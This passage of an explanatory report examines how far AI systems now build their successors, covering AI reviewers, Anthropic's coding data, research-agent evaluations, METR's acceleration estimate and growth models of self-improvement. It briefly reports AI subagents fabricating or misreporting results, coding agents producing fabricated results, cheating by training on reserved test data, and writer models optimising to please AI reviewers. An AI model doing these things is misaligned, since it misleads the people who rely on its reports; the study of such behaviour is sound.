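The gains on research papers were more robust. Three of the four AI reviewers did not evolve in the same search as the writers, and their average acceptance rate rose from about 26% to 44%. But those three accepted 5%, 40% and 86% of the best writer's papers, so they were hardly measuring the same thing. No human reviewed any of the papers. The result shows that the writers got better at satisfying AI reviewers, which is weak evidence that they did better research.

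AI reviewers also tend to favour AI writing. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both AI-written and human papers, and still agreed with the conference decisions 80% of the time. The correction was sensible, but it treats every one of those earlier acceptances as a mistake. If AI-written papers became better than human ones, the same reward would train reviewers to reject good work.

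Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring the evaluator to known examples prevents drift but also limits it to what those examples can measure. They suggest adding further goals on top of the anchor, and consider it an open question how far this can go.

Self-improvement loops seem to do worse without any outside check. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round restored progress. Another study in the survey found that rewards based on a model's own confidence tend to reinforce the mistakes it is most sure about.

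### Proofs, fast code and research

The quality of the available tests differs greatly between fields:

| Field | What a test can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether the proof is valid | Whether the theorem says what people meant, and whether it matters |
| Code speed | How long the code takes on certain inputs and hardware | Whether it is correct and fast on all others |
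| Open-ended research | What a particular experiment found | Whether the idea is sound, important and worth the cost |

A proof checker comes closest to an ideal evaluator. Unless it has a fault, it rejects every invalid proof, no matter how many candidates a system submits or how long it searches. The weak point is the statement of the theorem, because the checker also accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement.

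Speed is almost as easy to measure, but the test also has to check the program's output, because a program can be fast by skipping part of the work. The most useful results of automated search so far come from problems of this kind. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, found faster code for multiplying matrices, which Google used in its AI infrastructure. Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement is strongest where the tests are most reliable across the work they surveyed, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

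Research has no comparable test. Language models that judge other models' answers agree with people about 80% of the time, but they favour longer answers. Chen and colleagues tested twelve leading models on SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 research proposals taken from conference submissions that human reviewers had already rated. All twelve tended to overrate the proposals, and the researchers concluded that such models were not yet reliable enough to screen proposals alone.

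A system that could judge proposals perfectly would still need a way to choose which questions to ask. Chen and colleagues point out that a loop with honest and accurate tests can keep working on a question that is no longer worth answering.

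## What AI systems now contribute to building their successors

AI systems already do much of the work of building a frontier model, meaning a model near the limit of what anyone can currently train. Their share differs from step to step and tends to be largest where the result is easiest to test. The table gives a rough picture for late 2026, based mostly on evidence from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models:

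| Step | What AI systems do | What people and outside resources supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Suggest hypotheses and new combinations of known methods | The choice of problem and the overall direction |
| Code | Write most of it and check it for faults | Goals and further review |
| Data | Write, select and filter training examples | Text and measurements from the outside world, known answers |
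| Experiments | Design and run them, especially when a score defines success | Chips and scoring rules |
| Interpretation | Analyse results and suggest the next step | Decisions about which results to trust and when to give up |
| Large training runs | Find faults and help to train smaller models | Enormous computing power and the most important design decisions |
| Testing | Grade answers and look for cheating | New test questions, real users, outside evaluators |

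### Code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, a June essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The share had been a few percent before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure excludes scripts and experimental code, and the company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when those are included.

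The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark write that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, which evaluates AI systems, also argues that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research progress. Suppose an engineer used to spend half her time writing code and half deciding what to build and checking it. If the coding is now eight times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, she finishes projects about 1.8 times as fast.

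She would then also write only 1.8 times as much code, unless she took on work that had not been worth her time before. Engineers at Anthropic seem to be taking on such work. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, so probably nobody would have done so without Claude.

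In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with its best model compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Another copy of Claude now checks every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it found about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that had gone on to cause failures of the company's website.

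### Experiments with a score

Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program faster without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Comparing the models with the person is informative because they all start with the same program. A real training run would not speed up by a factor of 52, because the result depends on how inefficient the original program is.

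Claude agents have also worked on a research problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap a method closes between the weak model's performance and what the strong model would achieve if it trained on correct answers. If the weak model solves 60% of the test problems and the strong model would solve 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% closes half of the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the actual gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 worth of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

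*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. The tested model describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The tested model then decides what to try next. The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making them resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a common AI training chip.

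Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts tried each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2. Choosing better experiments then helps as much as using a chip twice as fast.

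GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03, while the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had one of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Because the whole interval is above 1, Opus 5.5 was very probably more efficient than the experts, though by an uncertain margin. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores relative to the experts' doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, without speeding up. Recent models have thus become much quicker at reaching an expert's score, but their lead at the end of the 40 hours has grown less.

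Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, so this result doesn't show that models cannot invent methods. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to make inventing a new method worthwhile for either group.

### Interpreting the results

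A result from one training run can be a fluke, because the same method gives slightly different scores each time. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured this variation and then ignored any improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. People usually changed one thing at a time, whereas Claude tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea halfway.

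Models are getting better at predicting experimental results, which can make an experiment unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. A simple baseline is to guess that the next score will equal the last one. Random variation limits how accurate any prediction can be, and the best models have closed about half of the gap between the baseline and that limit.

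Anthropic tested research judgement on 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. The best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

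Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so these percentages do not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because the same judge assessed every model on the same moments.

### Research without a score

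In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions with no automatic score. Each was the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded what the agents wrote. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

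An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on the model, plus credits for chips, and full web access. The agents searched the literature, repaired faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments, with little human help. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

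The agents' papers were much worse than their engineering. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent that studied personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that no approach of this kind works.

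Both agents had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults the human graders later found. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a new approach. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that was more generous than the rest. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

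Dishonesty did not cause the failure. Some subagents, which do work the main agent delegates, invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent noticed each time. By contrast, *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, cites an earlier study that found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold. The agent chose more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes, and it spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days.

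### Why the results are consistent

The agents in the shadow evaluations probably failed partly because they used weaker models than those now available. But Opus 4.8, which took part in those evaluations, had a compute multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal. It was therefore almost as efficient as the best human experts at choosing experiments, yet it could not write an acceptable paper.

The main difference is that TasteVal reports a score after every experiment, so an agent with a poor idea sees a poor score and tries something else. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to decide for itself what counted as progress. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of a missing score by hiding the scoring method in four of their tasks, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is what one would expect if models rely heavily on a clear score, but with only four tasks it could be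 chance, and the experts had not faced the harder version.

The word "open-ended" also covers very different tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its engineers' most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Nobody told Claude how to solve the problem, but everyone could see whether the jobs had stopped crashing, while a research paper has no such clear sign of success.

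AI can therefore greatly speed up a laboratory's work without being able to run the laboratory, because people can choose the questions and leave the scored work to agents. How much this can speed up AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from scored work. Favaro and Clark argue that most of it does, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

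### Data, large training runs and testing

Choosing data was one of the agents' weakest skills in the shadow evaluations, even though TasteVal includes selecting training data among its tasks. Having a score again makes a large difference, because an agent with a test that shows which model is better can compare two data sets by training a small model on each. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to judge whether their data could support a general conclusion, and they often judged badly.

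Large training runs are the step where AI contributes least on its own. METR found that AI could not yet make major advances on its own in the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". AI can contribute more easily to smaller runs. Kirgis and colleagues report that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. They add that the model's 81-page technical description does not mention this.

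AI systems do a lot of the testing, but people still check important results. In TasteVal, an agent based on Opus 5.5 searched every run for signs of cheating, and the researchers confirmed each case by hand. The most common violation among the invalid submissions was training on data reserved for checking the model. The agent found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest models.

### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

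METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the combined effect of these contributions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. They compared how fast it had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

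| Analysis | New rate divided by old rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before. METR thinks the rate has likely doubled but would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It offers two explanations for the lower estimate in the last row. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

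AI progress can speed up for reasons other than help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. People could have invented such models without help from AI. METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase.

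The 80% figure is much harder to check than the scores. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it admits that it could lose future access to AI companies if it criticises the redactions. Its estimate deserves considerable weight because it comes from outsiders who saw the data, but readers have to take part of it on trust.

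Anthropic's own statements have been slightly more cautious. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

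If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would need to be sped up roughly tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is consistent with her estimate. However, such self-reports are unreliable, and Cotra's figure depends on a very simple model of research.

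### Why AI research is not a closed loop

Some AI systems can already do research for a while without people. One system described in Chen and colleagues' July 2026 survey trained another model for four rounds. Such systems may not need a person to approve each step, but something outside them, usually a fixed test, still determines what counts as an improvement.

An AI laboratory receives many more external signals, and most of them would remain if AI systems replaced all of its researchers:

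| External signal | A mistake it can correct | Would it remain without human researchers? |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program | The new code crashes or is slower than the old code | Yes |
| Training experiments | A promising method produces a worse model | Yes, with enough chips |
| Test questions with known answers | A model has memorised its training examples | Yes, but someone or something must supply new questions |
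| New text, recordings and measurements | A model's knowledge is false or out of date | Yes |
| Other groups' publications | The laboratory is about to repeat a failed experiment | Yes, while others publish |
| Users' corrections and complaints | A model scores well but does its job badly | Yes |
| Outside evaluators | The laboratory overrates its own model | Yes, if they keep their access |
| Researchers' own judgement | The whole project pursues a pointless question | No |

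Chips and electricity determine how many experiments a laboratory can run, and so how quickly some of these signals arrive. They are not on the list because they do not correct anything by themselves.

We can therefore infer little about a laboratory like this from the mathematical limits on sealed programs, because the laboratory can take in far more information than its first model contained.

The signal in the last row is the hardest to replace. Most of the others show whether a program, model or answer works, but rarely whether a research direction is worth another month of work. If an automated laboratory can find that out only by running many expensive experiments, it may learn far too slowly. Someone with good judgement can stop a bad project early, which the agents in the shadow evaluations failed to do.

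### Forecasts of fully automated AI research

Favaro and Clark think AI systems could become able to build their successors alone sooner than most institutions are prepared for, though they give no date (their timeline has only "20XX"). They also think progress is unlikely to stall at today's level. Their main reason is that every ability Anthropic can measure has kept improving, including less tangible ones such as the quality of code. They think research judgement may improve in the same way, since models once failed to explain jokes and then learned to.

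Other forecasts include dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into a published forecasting model, which moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this extrapolation naive because it assumes that judgement in frontier research improves as fast as it does on small tasks with quick and reliable scores.

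Sceptics can use the same assumption, that progress so far has come mainly from tuning and combining known methods, to argue that progress could slow once those methods run out and further gains require new ideas. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that more data and computing power may not produce the judgement of a great researcher, and that shortages of chips or energy could also slow progress. The core members of Kirgis and colleagues' team who doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent can cite their own results as evidence, though these cover only two research questions.

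Some cautious forecasts have already proved too low. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's main estimate is well above that range, even if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration. But a forecaster who underestimated the pace of assisted research could still be right about full automation. If AI did 95% of a laboratory's work and people had to do the rest, research would be much faster but would still stop whenever the people stopped working.

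Repeating the shadow evaluations with newer models would therefore be more informative about full automation than another record on a scored task. Kirgis and colleagues plan to do this with more papers and stronger models. If those agents learn to abandon a failing approach and find a better one, the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 will look much more plausible. If they write better code but still persist with weak ideas, people will probably have to choose the research direction for longer.

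## Whether improvements in AI research compound

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, but we cannot infer from this whether progress will keep accelerating. AI assistance could double the pace once without raising it further. Its effect could also fade as the remaining improvements get harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself only if each successor speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next improvement.

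Economists study this question with a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is software efficiency, which doubles when a new method gets the same result with half the computation. $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which it rises, $R$ is research effort and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated work. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if it is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ were zero, the same effort would always bring the same percentage gain.

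The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, called the returns to research, is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

### Slowing, steady and accelerating progress

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that $\lambda$ is 1. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling of efficiency also takes more work than the last:

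- **With r = 0.5**, cumulative effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double, so each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers need twice as long to do it.
- **With r = 1**, each doubling takes twice as much work, and twice as many researchers finish it in the same time.
- **With r = 2**, each doubling takes only 1.41 times as much work, so twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time.

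If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take this long:

| r | 2nd doubling | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 | 96 | 192 | About a million years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 20 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 3.4 years |

In all three cases, every successor is better than its maker and the chain never ends. With r = 0.5, progress resembles that of Lenski's bacteria, which keep getting fitter, but ever more slowly. With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, much like the generations in Chalmers's example. The model must therefore fail at some point, but that could happen after an enormous gain.

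### Estimates of the returns to research

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that fields from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research effort to keep growing at the same rate (recounted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). This is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it does not rule out an accelerating chain, because ideas get harder to find in all three cases above, including r = 2. Unlike human researchers who invent a better chip, AI researchers who invent more efficient software increase their own number, because more of them can then run on the same chips.

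When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, r is the yearly doubling rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has doubled about 1.33 times a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 1.24 times, so r is about 1.33/1.24, or 1.07.

Others have applied similar reasoning to different kinds of software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson surveyed several areas of AI in 2025, and Ege Erdil and colleagues had studied chess programs the year before. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, relied on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted published papers as a measure of effort. The last column of the table shows what each central estimate would mean for the time per doubling if AI did all the research and $\lambda$ were 1:

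| Source | Kind of software | r | Range | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | – | 1 to 4 | Up to 41% shorter |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 15% longer |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 13% shorter |
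| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 28% shorter |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 4% shorter |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Even if r is above 1, progress may accelerate only slowly. At r = 1.07, ten doublings would shorten the time per doubling by only about a third.

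In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of the higher estimates, with r staying between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They found that if nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

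#### Why the estimates are weak

Nobody knows how fast software efficiency is growing. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that range from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples every year, these estimates imply values of r from 0.37, at which the chain slows, to 2.1, at which it becomes explosive.

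Effort is just as hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill point out that a count of papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. A count of one company's staff leaves out the academics whose work it uses. If academic research has grown more slowly than the companies have, the estimates overstate the growth in total effort, and the true r is higher.

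The model may not hold in the situation that matters most, when the research workforce multiplies a thousandfold, because Jones designed it for economies that grow by a few percent a year. It has no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress at once, even though experiments take time. It also treats a better researcher as equivalent to some number of worse ones, but Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little impact on the world.

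Tadepalli deals with this last problem by separating progress in the share of research tasks AI can do from progress in how much work it does per chip on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. If AI only gets more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to be spread across more of them.

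He estimates returns of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure of 3.45 depends on the strong assumption that the time a person needs for a task determines whether AI can do it. The agents in the shadow evaluations handled long stretches of engineering but failed at judgements that may take a good researcher an afternoon.

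#### Are current models past the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each gain in model capability would have to speed up research for progress to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They take r to be about 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, because both have roughly tripled every year. A gain of 4.5 points must then at least double research output, an increase of about 15% per point.

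The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable advantage. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded, and the fourfold figure is probably too high.

However, an average over the whole period can hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

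### When experiments need chips

The three cases above treat researchers as the only input, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking and programming and six months of computation. Even infinitely fast thinking and programming could only double the pace, as with the engineer who spends half her time writing code.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more chips per researcher. When σ is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for any shortage of chips, but when it is below 1, the shortage caps research output however many researchers there are. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows once output nears that cap.

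Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculated this ceiling for the case in which researchers and chips matter equally at the start:

| σ | Greatest possible speed-up with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (the project above) | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

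One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between workers and equipment at about 0.7. If AI research were similar, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed up research only about sixfold.

#### Two estimates with opposite results

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research itself. They collected data on wages, staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They then measured how strongly the companies shifted from people to chips as computing became far cheaper relative to wages. They found a σ of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily substitute for chips.

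They then repeated the analysis, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments close in size to a laboratory's biggest training runs, because smaller experiments may reveal little about large models. The biggest runs grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing got cheaper. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional large experiments.

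These opposite conclusions come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The data on research computing are very rough. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

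#### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Tom Davidson gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck than in manufacturing. More efficient software lets a laboratory run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips. The studies of other industries also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers much more intelligent. Finally, the number of near-frontier experiments that the world's chips could run fell over the past decade, and he sees no sign that this slowed software progress.

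The last argument is the most persuasive, though a simultaneous rise in the number of researchers may have masked a slowdown. He put the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%, by which he means at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware.

A reader of his essay objected to the formula behind the ceilings, which treats researchers and chips symmetrically. If σ were about 0.7, the formula would imply that a laboratory whose only computer was a man with an abacus could make its research only a few times faster by switching to modern chips. That is absurd, which suggests that no single value of σ holds over such large changes.

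In the middle case, σ is exactly 1. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two thirds of research spending goes to computing. If so, doubling only the researchers raises total research effort by 26%, and the effective r falls to a third of its original value. Their estimate of r for language models would drop from 1.89 to 0.63, so progress would slow, although it would have no ceiling. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed.

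Experiments with AI agents offer more direct evidence. In one version of Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. Across four settings, the model achieved more with the same chips the more it wrote. It often made numerical predictions of its results beforehand and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. Thinking can therefore replace some computation, at least on small problems that can be scored quickly.

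In another test, better chips did not help. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated eight projects by OpenAI's Codex agent on much faster chips, the agent's average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper attributes this to poor experimental design. The agent already had more computing power than it could use well. A better agent might use all its computing power and then be limited by it.

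### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models already help to build their successors, but he expects progress to look closer to a straight line than to an explosion. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that friction will absorb much of what each new model adds:

- **Narrow targets.** Agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. By his estimate, over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance.
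- **Too many similar agents.** A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas.
- **Competition for resources.** Experiments can cost millions of dollars, so people will keep arguing about which ones to fund.

The best reply to Lambert is that losses prevent acceleration only if they are large enough. Human researchers also duplicate each other's work, struggle to coordinate and fight over budgets. The historical estimates of r come from organisations with these problems, so they already include the losses. Lambert therefore has to show that the losses would be considerably larger for AI researchers than for human ones.

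Using AI agents as researchers might lower $\lambda$, because a thousand copies of one model are less varied than a thousand people. Halving $\lambda$ would also halve r, reducing the estimate of r for language models from 1.89 to 0.95. But a laboratory could train its agents to differ from one another, or use more efficient software to run fewer, better agents.

The limit on how many tasks a person can assign also disappears if AI learns to manage research, not just carry it out. Lambert replies that AI managers will soon run into the same problem. He is probably right about present systems, since the agents in the shadow evaluations stuck with weak ideas even when they had money left. His argument is much less convincing for systems that could do every part of a researcher's job, because most of the friction he describes comes from the parts that AI still does badly.

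### How much room is left

An accelerating chain of improvements can also end because little is left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity, which can never become more than twice as efficient. If AI can improve only some of the software, the rest soon accounts for nearly all the cost. Progress would then speed up only temporarily. Some improvements also help only in very large training runs, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could not benefit from them.

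Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency could rise by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (at least a millionfold) before reaching its limits. Both ends of that range are guesses. At the common estimate of a threefold gain per year, reaching the limits would take 13 to 34 years.

Physics sets firmer limits on hardware. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts and performs roughly 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations per second, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, more than 200 million times the minimum for one bit. A single operation handles many bits, but even if it erased a thousand of them, the chip would still use over 200,000 times the minimum. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go below Landauer's limit.

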